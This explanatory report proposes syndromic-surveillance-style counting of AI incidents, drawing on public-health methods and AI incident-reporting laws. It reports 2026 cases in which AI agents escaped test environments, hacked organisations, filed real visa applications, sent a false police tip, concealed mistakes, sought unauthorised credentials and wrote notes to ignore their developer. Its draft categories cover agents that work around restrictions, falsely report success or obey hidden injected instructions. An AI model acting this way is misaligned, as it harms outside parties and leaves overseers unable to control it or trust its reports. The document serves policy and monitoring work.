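# Syndromic surveillance as a model for counting AI incidents across competing developers

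## How syndromic surveillance works and why it is considered for AI

In syndromic surveillance, health departments count early signs of illness, such as emergency visits for fever and cough, in near real time, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. They do this to notice an unusual rise in illness while there is still time to respond. A "syndrome" is a group of symptoms or complaints that analysts count together, and the most familiar is "influenza-like illness". The United States and England both run national syndromic surveillance systems.

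Researchers who study AI failures have recently begun to borrow from syndromic surveillance. Developers could send weekly counts of incidents involving their AI systems to an outside body, much as hospitals report visits to a health department, and that body could add up the counts and look for a rise. But hospitals report illness they did not cause, while developers would report failures of their own products to a body that also receives reports from their rivals. This difference affects nearly every step of the comparison.

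### One emergency visit, from the front desk to the analyst

Suppose a man with a fever and a bad cough walks into an emergency department. Before a doctor sees him, someone at the desk asks what is wrong and types a few words, perhaps "fever cough x3 days". This entry is called the chief complaint.

The hospital's record system then sends a message to the local or state health department, or to a regional exchange that handles records for many providers. According to *About NSSP*, a page on which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, the US federal public-health agency) describes its national programme, the message contains the chief complaint, diagnosis codes, some patient characteristics and a location, with identifying details removed. The department or exchange forwards it to CDC's BioSense Platform, a shared cloud system. Analysts can use the data within 24 hours of the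 visit.

Next, software sorts the visit by syndrome. A written rule, called the case definition, specifies which words and codes place a visit in each syndrome. The rule for influenza-like illness might require fever with either cough or sore throat, in which case this man qualifies. He would not have qualified if the clerk had typed only "cough". From then on, he appears only as one case in his county's count of influenza-like illness for that Tuesday.

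Analysts read the counts in the Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-based Epidemics (ESSENCE), which compares each count with a baseline, the number of visits expected if nothing unusual is happening. The baseline should come from the area's own past, because emergency room use differs between districts even in a quiet week. If the county normally has 30 such visits on a January Tuesday and this time has 52, the excess is 22. The software raises an alert if the excess is larger than a threshold the health department chose beforehand.

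The alert only prompts a human review. An epidemiologist reads the records of the visits that triggered it, checks whether they cluster in one age group or one hospital, considers ordinary explanations such as a change in how a hospital codes complaints, and decides whether to follow up by phone.

### Counting symptoms and reporting diagnoses

The older way of tracking disease starts with a diagnosis. Clinicians and laboratories must report each case of certain "notifiable" diseases, such as measles and Salmonella infection, to the health department, which opens a file on the patient, investigates, and passes the case on to CDC. According to MeriTalk's *CDC disease tracking system modernization jeopardized by cuts*, 23 state, tribal, local and territorial departments keep those files in software that CDC gives them free.

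Laboratory confirmation of influenza or COVID-19 can take days or weeks (Network for Public Health Law, *Syndromic Surveillance*, 2025), and final national figures take much longer. The CDC announced in *About Surveillance Updates* that it would reconcile and publish the annual figures for 2024 and 2025 together in 2026, while continuing to release weekly data. A project to provide real-time information on 127 notifiable diseases might have shortened the delay, but the US health department halted it indefinitely in September 2025 (Silencing Science Tracker, *HHS Indefinitely Pauses CDC Infectious Disease Data Project*, 2025).

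The delay in notifiable-disease reporting allows time to confirm the diagnosis. A confirmed case of measles is a known disease in a known person at a known address, so a single case can be reason enough to act. Syndromic surveillance is faster but less specific. Nobody knows what the man in the January example has, and the 52 visits in his county's count are probably a mixture of influenza, COVID-19 and several other things. None of those visits would justify an investigation by itself.

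Vague data can still show harms that no laboratory test or single diagnosis captures. The Network for Public Health Law gives the example of a wildfire, after which emergency visits rise. A new disease also has no test at first, so only the pattern of complaints can reveal it. Health departments therefore run syndromic systems alongside traditional ones. Kelly Henning, writing from New York City's health department when many syndromic systems were new, cautioned that they do not replace traditional surveillance or direct calls from physicians about unusual cases.

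### From city systems to a national programme

The search for earlier warning of outbreaks began before the terrorist attacks of September 2001, as Henning (2003) noted in *Microbial Threats to Health*. New York City set up its first syndromic surveillance systems in 1995 to catch outbreaks of waterborne illness, and in 1998 it began monitoring ambulance calls daily for influenza-like illness, according to *New York City syndromic surveillance systems* (2004). Around the same time, a medical resident at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research was searching military clinic visits for outbreaks, and a group at Johns Hopkins University was combining data on civilian emergency visits, medicine sales and school absences. *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)* reports that ESSENCE grew out of a collaboration between those two projects.

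After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, syndromic surveillance grew from a handful of local projects into national policy. New York added emergency patients' chief complaints, pharmacy sales and worker absenteeism to the data it monitored. Congress passed a bioterrorism preparedness act in 2002, and in 2003 CDC launched BioSense, which began with data from the outpatient clinics of the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs. *Summary of data reported to CDC's national automated biosurveillance system, 2008* reports that 83% of the state, territorial and large-city health departments that answered a survey had a syndromic system by 2007–2008. Congress and local health authorities criticised the early BioSense over its cost and usefulness, and some hospital leaders were reluctant to share data directly with the government. CDC later redesigned the system to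 build on state and local data, and the platform now serves the National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP).

Bioterrorism turned out to be rare, and health agencies began using the systems for other purposes. *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response*, a Canadian study, describes how their role widened from detecting outbreaks early to monitoring a population's health continuously, including providing reassurance during mass gatherings that nothing is amiss. Nebraska uses the data to follow drug overdoses, and Kansas publishes figures on heat-related illness. At the programme's February 2026 symposium, described in CDC's *Advancing Syndromic Surveillance Through Connection*, participants also discussed violence, injury and environmental hazards. England's service has broadened similarly. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* (Elliot, Hughes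 and colleagues, 2024) reports that it receives data on more than 200,000 patient encounters a day, which analysts follow through over 140 indicators.

CDC reports that the American programme covers 85% of the country's emergency departments and receives over 10.2 million electronic messages a day from more than 7,500 facilities. At least 90% of emergency departments take part in 38 states, according to CDC's *PHDS Progress Highlights*. CDC's *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026* sets a goal of 86% of departments nationally, with all 50 states, the District of Columbia and at least two territories. CDC also scheduled the processing of incoming messages to move to a new agency-wide platform between May and the end of summer 2026, while keeping ESSENCE as the tool that analysts use.

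CDC as a whole is in worse shape than the programme. ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reported in October that CDC was slow to hire more than a year after losing 30% of its workforce. Scientific American's *A ‘shadow CDC’ is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data* describes a study that found 38 CDC databases on pause in 2025. Most concerned vaccination, but a handful covered emergency visits for respiratory disease and deaths from overdose. None of this shows that the syndromic programme has stopped. CDC was still publishing emergency-visit figures in November 2026, when it reported a 42% rise in visits for influenza within one week (Jeffries, *Flu’s early surge sends ED visits up 42% in 1 week*, 2026).

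### The case for an AI counterpart

Developers test AI models before releasing them, but many risks depend on who uses a model and for what. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University argue that security weaknesses, misuse and ethical failures may become apparent only after release, and they recommend adverse-event reporting like that long used in medicine and transport. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that if developers and users both report incidents to one place, government learns more of what industry already knows, and the two can coordinate on fixes. These proposals mostly resemble notifiable-disease reporting, because they collect reports of particular events. Health departments also keep routine counts, and a similar count of AI incidents would complement the individual reports.

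The first reason to want syndromic surveillance for AI is that each developer sees only its own systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that the signs of a single incident may be spread across a developer, its cloud provider and the companies that build on its model, so that no one party sees them all.

Pooling could make a rise in incidents much easier to see than it is in any one developer's log. In an invented example, five developers, A to E, offer AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents run 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 million sessions a week, and each developer records on average one incident for every two million sessions, such as an agent working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The average weekly counts are 20, 15, 7.5, 5 and 2.5, or 50 in all. A new trick for misusing agents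 then spreads among users, and incidents rise by 40% at every developer. Developer E's average goes from 2.5 to 3.5, a change its staff could not distinguish from chance. Even A, going from 20 to 28, has only weak evidence, because chance alone commonly moves a count of 20 by four or five. The total rises by 20, from 50 to 70, while chance commonly moves a total of 50 by only about seven.

The arithmetic depends on a cause that all five developers share. If E alone releases a faulty model and its incidents double, the total rises only from 50 to 52.5, and the increase is easier to see in E's own records than in the pooled count. Hospital counts rise together because the same virus spreads among their patients. Rival developers also have some things in common, such as attack techniques that circulate online, shared software components and similar training methods. Much of the value of pooling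 depends on how many of their incidents come from shared causes, which is an open question.

A second reason is that small events may come before large ones. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* by suggesting that every serious incident may have less severe antecedents, and that routinely responding when a type of incident grows rapidly could lower the risk of catastrophe. They give no data for this. Sidhu and colleagues have somewhat stronger support, because other dangerous industries routinely track near misses, meaning events that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so. They found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also report a separate argument for counting small events, whether or not they precede large ones, which is that some harms look trivial individually but are severe in aggregate.

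Reports of single incidents don't show trends unless someone combines them. The European Union's AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that each report triggers its own investigation, that the reports go to different authorities, and that no authority has a mandate to consolidate them. Yet when the same researchers interviewed people who work on AI risk in government, industry, universities and civil society, interviewees repeatedly said they wanted to know which harms were becoming more frequent or more severe.

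For now, anyone looking for a trend in AI incidents has to use public databases, which draw largely on news reports. Abraham and colleagues tested how well this works for driverless cars by comparing the AI Incident Database, which is built from media accounts, with the mandatory collision reports held by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state's records reached 22. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they moved in step and 0 that they had no linear relation. Some of that weakness is inevitable, because the database has many months with no incidents and so cannot closely track the state's records. But its reports were also late, arriving an average of 170 days after the incident. A few very late entries inflate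 that average, and the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day, but the driverless-car delay is still far longer than the 24 hours it takes to report an emergency visit.

As of December 2026, syndromic surveillance of general-purpose AI appears to be only a proposal. No known system has competing developers routinely send incident counts to a common body, though a private arrangement among a few companies or a scheme begun in the autumn could have escaped notice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, lists incidents of AI subversion among the basic measures that researchers have yet to develop for tracking how far AI automates its own research. California's rules for driverless cars are the closest existing example. Every company that tests such cars on public roads must report each collision within ten days and its total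 mileage every year, so anyone can calculate collision counts and rates across companies. The companies report individual collisions, however, rather than sending counts.

The proposal also relies on parallels between the two fields, several of which are loose. A sick person seeks help, whereas an AI incident is counted only if a monitor or a user notices it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of recorded incidents. The figure does not include incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

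| Health system | Possible AI counterpart | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visit | A session or conversation that a monitor or user flags | Doubtful: patients present themselves, while someone has to notice an incident |
| Syndrome | A category of incident, such as "agent worked around a restriction" | Reasonable: both group events before anyone knows the cause, though developers have no agreed categories |
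| Hospital | A developer | Doubtful: the developer built the product that failed, and it competes with the other reporters |
| Region | A model version, a product or a sector of use | Doubtful: one model can have users everywhere at once, and versions change within months |
| Health department | A custodian, meaning a body that receives and stores the counts and decides who sees them | Doubtful: no body yet holds this role across developers |

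## What AI developers report now, and to whom

Companies that build the largest AI models already have to report some incidents to governments, and two more American states will require reports from the start of 2027. As in notifiable-disease reporting, the developer sends a case report describing one incident, and an agency reads it and decides what to do. None of the laws requires an aggregate count, which is the number of incidents of a given kind in a given period, without the individual records.

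### Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The public can also send reports, but the office only has to review those from developers.

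Very few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Stealing, tampering with or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts if someone dies or is injured as a result. Losing control of a model counts if the model kills or injures someone. So does harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature limits to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only kind of incident that can qualify before any harm has happened. It counts if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

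New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, both laws require reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, but define a reportable incident in essentially the same way. The article concludes that no "breakout", in which an AI agent escapes its test environment and reaches outside systems, had clearly met that definition by the end of November 2026. New York and Illinois will therefore receive the same rare reports as California, but sooner after each incident.

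The European Union sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining kinds of harm. Providers of high-risk AI systems have a separate duty to report to national authorities.

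| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities |
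| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU, AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office |

SB 53 also contains the closest thing in law to an aggregate count. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report will be of little use for noticing a rise in incidents. An incident from February 2027 might not appear until January 2028, and because the figures are anonymous, nobody outside the office could divide one developer's incidents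 by its amount of use. The threshold for a critical safety incident is a bigger problem. If no breakout so far has clearly met it, the first report may have no incidents to count.

Large AI developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable interval. California law therefore already provides for regular filings from competing AI companies to one public body. However, these filings contain each company's judgement of what might go wrong, and the law doesn't require a count of incidents that have happened.

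### The incidents of 2026 and how long developers took to report them

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI.

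OpenAI notified the EU of the attack, but it is unclear whether it had to, because the attack killed and injured nobody and did no serious damage to property. The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding. The AI Office still judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

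Anthropic's cases were stranger and did less damage. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. The copy failed to load, so the model found and submitted the real form on the State Department's website, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It filed 20 applications in all. Anthropic reported them to the department, and an official there said none had gone through and no system was compromised, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

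In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials that nobody had authorised them to use, and uploaded files to public websites. The earliest incident was eleven months old. OpenAI also set itself deadlines of six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, said that OpenAI was doing this voluntarily because the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

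In the table, a dash marks a date that none of these accounts gives.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer told others | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Summer 2026 | – | – | California: no, according to state officials. EU: unclear |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | – | – | A month after noticing, by email to a general public inbox | No US law clearly did |
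| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | Summer 2026 | – | Told the public after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked | No US law clearly did |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August 2026 | – | Told the State Department on 8 October | No US law clearly did |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 2026 | Late September | Told the police in early October | No US law clearly did |
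| Six further OpenAI incidents | From October 2025 | – | Told the public on 16 September 2026 | OpenAI described the disclosure as voluntary |

A stricter deadline would have shortened only some of these delays. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip and then at most about two weeks to tell the police. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so Anthropic would probably have met the deadline even if a false tip had counted as a critical safety incident.

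Developers' own monitoring missed a lot in 2026. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Such a loose estimate suggests nobody had a reliable count.

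The disclosures are also hard to turn into numbers afterwards. Most accounts treat Anthropic's visa applications as one episode, but there were 20 submissions, one in May and 19 in August. Someone counting submissions by month would have seen a steep rise in August, two months before the State Department heard anything. But the 19 may all have come from one badly built test, in which case counting them separately would exaggerate the problem. In one of OpenAI's six incidents, a model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its developer, and Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI found 27 affected notes. A case report can explain these details in a paragraph, but counting incidents requires a rule, written in advance, for whether to record those notes as one event or 27.

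### What federal agencies ask for

The United States has no federal law that clearly requires developers to report breakouts. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It uses the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, "super intelligence".

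The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It need not involve hacking, since an unauthorised payment or an unauthorised message to an outsider can qualify. The agencies define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

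This threshold is far lower than SB 53's and much closer to what a surveillance system would count. The visa applications appear to fit the definition, and Hoefer uses them to illustrate it. Many cases of an agent working around a restriction when it should have stopped would also fit, though each company would decide how many are "significant". Developers A to E recorded this kind of incident in the earlier example.

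The definition leaves out events in which an attacker directs the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads. The agencies treat the agent's actions in these cases as instructed and do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. That makes sense for engineers who want to know whether a model misbehaves by itself, but a pooled count restricted to control incidents could entirely miss a rise like the one in the earlier example, which came from a new trick for misusing agents.

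After an incident, the agencies want developers to preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen the controls before they resume. The agencies also want them to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. These measures all concern single events, and none of the ten practices is a regular count. Developers would also struggle to produce comparable counts for now, because the agencies tell each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work.

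NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists sharing incident information as future work, along with working out which responsibilities fall to a model's developer, the company that deploys the model and the user.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, is also working on a reporting process. President Trump formed it at the end of September, when leading developers signed a non-binding accord on safety controls and outside audits. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but Aydogan notes that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

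The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, is responsible for building the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan (2026) also reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Because the system is meant to cover jailbreaks, it could record the misuse that the definition of a control incident excludes.

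In November the task force changed its approach. At a meeting on the 12th, officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that companies would be more willing to report critical incidents, according to Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. The meeting also covered ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites a Reuters story. Reports from organisations under attack would be valuable for counting incidents because they do not depend on the developer having noticed.

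The latest news, from the first week of December, is that the six companies in the accord (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists five dated commitments, none of which deals with incident reports. Michael's reporting system appears to be unfinished.

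### Proposals for wider reporting, and what developers tell each other

According to the GovAI brief, several jurisdictions already had reporting rules at the time of the 2026 incidents, yet the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that rogue agents had breached and the developers' own announcements. GovAI also objects that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after an incident or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

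Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would greatly increase the number of reports. Governments would require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, where most of the known cases from 2026 arose. A third, more reliable attribution of agents, would help outsiders contribute, since a company that finds a strange agent in its systems can't easily complain to the developer without knowing whose agent it is. The other four are to specify what data developers must preserve, investigate serious cases independently, test safe harbours (legal promises not to use a good-faith report against the company that made it), and check that developers have fixed the failure. These measures would produce more and better case reports, but they don't include regular counts.

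Even a complete set of reports from the large developers would miss incidents with open models, because anyone can download and run these models and no developer watches those sessions. In response to New York's new rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Health departments similarly miss people who stay at home when they are ill, and they partly fill that gap with other data such as pharmacy sales. The nearest equivalents for open models would probably be reports from victims and from companies that host the models or the agents.

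Developers also share some information privately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. It announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. The Forum's work was on the agenda at NIST's May workshop. The workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, which is continuous, runs in several directions and aims at prevention, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a government body about a qualifying incident.

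In some respects the Forum's exchange is closer to surveillance than any of the laws are, because it is continuous and brings rivals together under an agreement they have already signed. It also works well for warning others about a particular flaw. If developer A finds the new trick for misusing agents, it can tell B to E before their users discover it. But A has to recognise the trick first, and a pooled count is meant to help before any developer has recognised it. There is no public sign that the Forum's members exchange regular counts.

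Lowering the threshold for case reports would not produce such counts either, at least not without an unreasonable amount of work. The five invented developers record a total of 50 incidents a week, or 2,600 a year. Probably none would qualify under SB 53, so California's yearly total would stay at zero even if the weekly figure rose from 50 to 70. If the developers instead treated every incident as a control incident and followed the federal practices in full, they would have to produce 2,600 root-cause analyses and after-action reports a year, more than a thousand of them from A. Companies would have a strong incentive to decide that most of these incidents were not "significant". Counting the same incidents would take five numbers a week, one from each developer, and the developers could save full investigations for weeks when the total looked unusual.

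## Defining the categories to be counted

The weekly total of 50 incidents in the invented example depends on developers A to E agreeing on what they are counting. Health departments use case definitions to reach that agreement. Even a careful definition works much better for some categories than others.

### From a typed complaint to a syndrome

The simplest rules are Boolean, meaning they search for keywords joined by "and" and "or". *Development and validation of an automated emergency department-based syndromic surveillance system* (Bouchouar, Hetman and Hanley, 2021) describes such a rule from Yukon, Canada. It counts a visit as influenza-like illness if the record mentions fever and cough, plus either a sore throat or a general symptom such as dizziness or muscle pain. A doctor's diagnosis of influenza also qualifies. Each symptom in the rule stands for a list of words and abbreviations,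 because busy nurses write "N&V" for nausea and vomiting.

Diagnosis codes avoid the spelling problem because every hospital uses the same code for the same illness, but they often arrive too late. Free text arrives sooner but is easy to misread. Suppose a nurse types "fever since Sun, vomiting x4, no cough, denies sore throat". A keyword search finds "fever", "cough" and "sore throat", so the visit meets the Yukon rule for influenza-like illness. But the patient has neither a cough nor a sore throat, and probably has a stomach infection.

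Language-processing software can remove the denied symptoms first. *Evaluation of natural language processing from emergency department computerized medical records* (Gerbier, Yarovaya and colleagues, 2011) describes a system in Lyon that splits each sentence into phrases at commas and joining words, deletes any phrase containing a negation, and matches the rest to standard medical codes. It would correctly reduce the invented complaint to fever and vomiting, but it would presumably also delete "no relief from cough" and lose a real symptom. In a comparison with an epidemiologist's coding of 100 records, the system found 85.8% of the relevant medical concepts, and 79.1% of the concepts it proposed were correct.

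Researchers now use large language models for the same task, and these also make mistakes. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports on a model that checked 2,977 British police logs for signs that someone involved was vulnerable. The model overcounted all four types of vulnerability, and the estimates fell once the researchers corrected them using human reviews.

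### Measuring how good a rule is

Suppose 1,000 people visit an emergency department and 100 of them really have an influenza-like illness.

| | Has the illness | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags the visit | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Rule does not flag it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rule's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged visits that are real cases, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Its specificity is the share of visits that are not real cases and that it does not flag, here 860 of 900, or about 96%.

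Positive predictive value falls sharply when the illness is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 visitors were ill, the same rule would flag eight of them along with 44 healthy people, and its positive predictive value would drop to 15%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, notes that when about one record in a thousand is a real case, false positives outnumber true ones unless specificity is nearly perfect.

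AI incidents may be far rarer than that. Developers A to E run 100 million sessions a week and record 50 incidents. If those were the only real incidents, a classifier that caught all 50 and had a specificity of 99.9% would also flag about 100,000 harmless sessions. A developer would need a second, stricter check on the flagged sessions before reporting a count.

Careful checking made the Yukon team's rules more accurate, but it took work. The team ran the rules on about 19,000 visits, and two epidemiologists reviewed the visits that were flagged. Positive predictive values ranged from 49% to 90% across the syndromes. The team then added "no" and "denies" as negating words and removed the code for abdominal pain from the gastrointestinal rule, because only about a fifth of the visits with that code were relevant. After these changes, the values ranged from 63% to 94%.

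For mumps, the share of flagged visits that were genuine matches rose from 51% to 94%, but the number of flagged visits fell from 57 to 17. Those figures imply about 29 genuine matches before the change and 16 after it, so the more precise rule missed nearly half of the cases the old one had found. The team reviewed only flagged visits, so it could not count the cases both versions missed or calculate sensitivity.

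### Why some syndromes are unreliable

Often nobody knows which category a visit truly belongs in, so the best available test is whether two imperfect sources agree. *The National Capitol Region's Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance System* (Begier, Sockwell and colleagues, 2003) compared two such sources for 3,919 emergency visits to two Washington-area hospitals in December 2001. One reviewer sorted every visit into one of eight syndromes using only the patient's complaint, then sorted them all again using only the doctor's diagnosis at discharge.

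They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare categories. Classifying by complaint put 32 visits in the neurologic syndrome, classifying by diagnosis put 13 there, and only two visits were in both groups. The two methods still agreed on 98.95% of visits, because nearly all visits were plainly not neurologic. But chance alone would have produced 98.86% agreement, so kappa was only 0.085.

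| Syndrome | Visits by complaint | Visits by diagnosis | Visits in both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 524 | 416 | 339 | 0.684 |
| Gastrointestinal | 519 | 363 | 314 | 0.677 |
| Unspecified infection | 151 | 105 | 56 | 0.419 |
| Sepsis | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0.105 |
| Neurologic | 32 | 13 | 2 | 0.085 |
| All eight syndromes | 3,919 | 3,919 | 3,260 | 0.639 |

Sepsis did badly because the rule relied on clinical terms such as "septic shock", which patients don't use to describe their complaints. The neurologic syndrome was meant to catch meningitis and botulism, but most of the visits placed there by the complaint alone involved confusion or reduced consciousness, which can also come from a stroke, low blood sugar or fainting. Deaths were also rare but had a kappa of 0.631, so rarity doesn't explain the poor results. A category works well when the person who writes the first record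 can see its defining feature, as front-desk staff can with coughing but usually can't with sepsis.

The Washington system also had a problem that would recur with AI developers. A few of its hospitals supplied only diagnoses, and not every hospital reported every day. Classifying visits by complaint put more of them in the respiratory syndrome than classifying by diagnosis did, so the syndrome's share of all visits could change from day to day just because different hospitals had reported.

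### Three draft categories for AI agents

The unit in the table below is a session, so an agent that breaks the same rule five times in one session adds one to the count. The rules are drafts for illustration.

| Category | Count the session if | Leave it out if | Borderline event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent worked around a restriction | The agent met a block or an explicit prohibition, then got the forbidden result another way | The user or operator authorised that workaround, or staff provoked it in a test | The agent cannot open a customer file, so it reads the same data from an unprotected backup |
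| Agent falsely reported success | The agent told the user that work was finished or tested, and the session's record contradicts this or contains no test | The agent named the specific gap in the same message | The agent lists a menu link as "verified working" on a page it could not open |
| Agent obeyed hidden instructions | The agent followed an instruction in a web page, email or file that did not come from its user or operator | The agent ignored the instruction, or following it was part of the task | A shop's page tells visitors to join a mailing list to see prices, and the agent signs the user up |

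If an agent is denied access to data and then gets it from a backup, one developer might count an incident, while another might not because nobody had restricted the backup. If an agent joins a mailing list while shopping because an outsider's instruction told it to, one developer might count that because the user never approved the instruction, while another might see an ordinary step in shopping. Hidden instructions need their own category partly because the federal definition of a control incident excludes events that an attacker directs.

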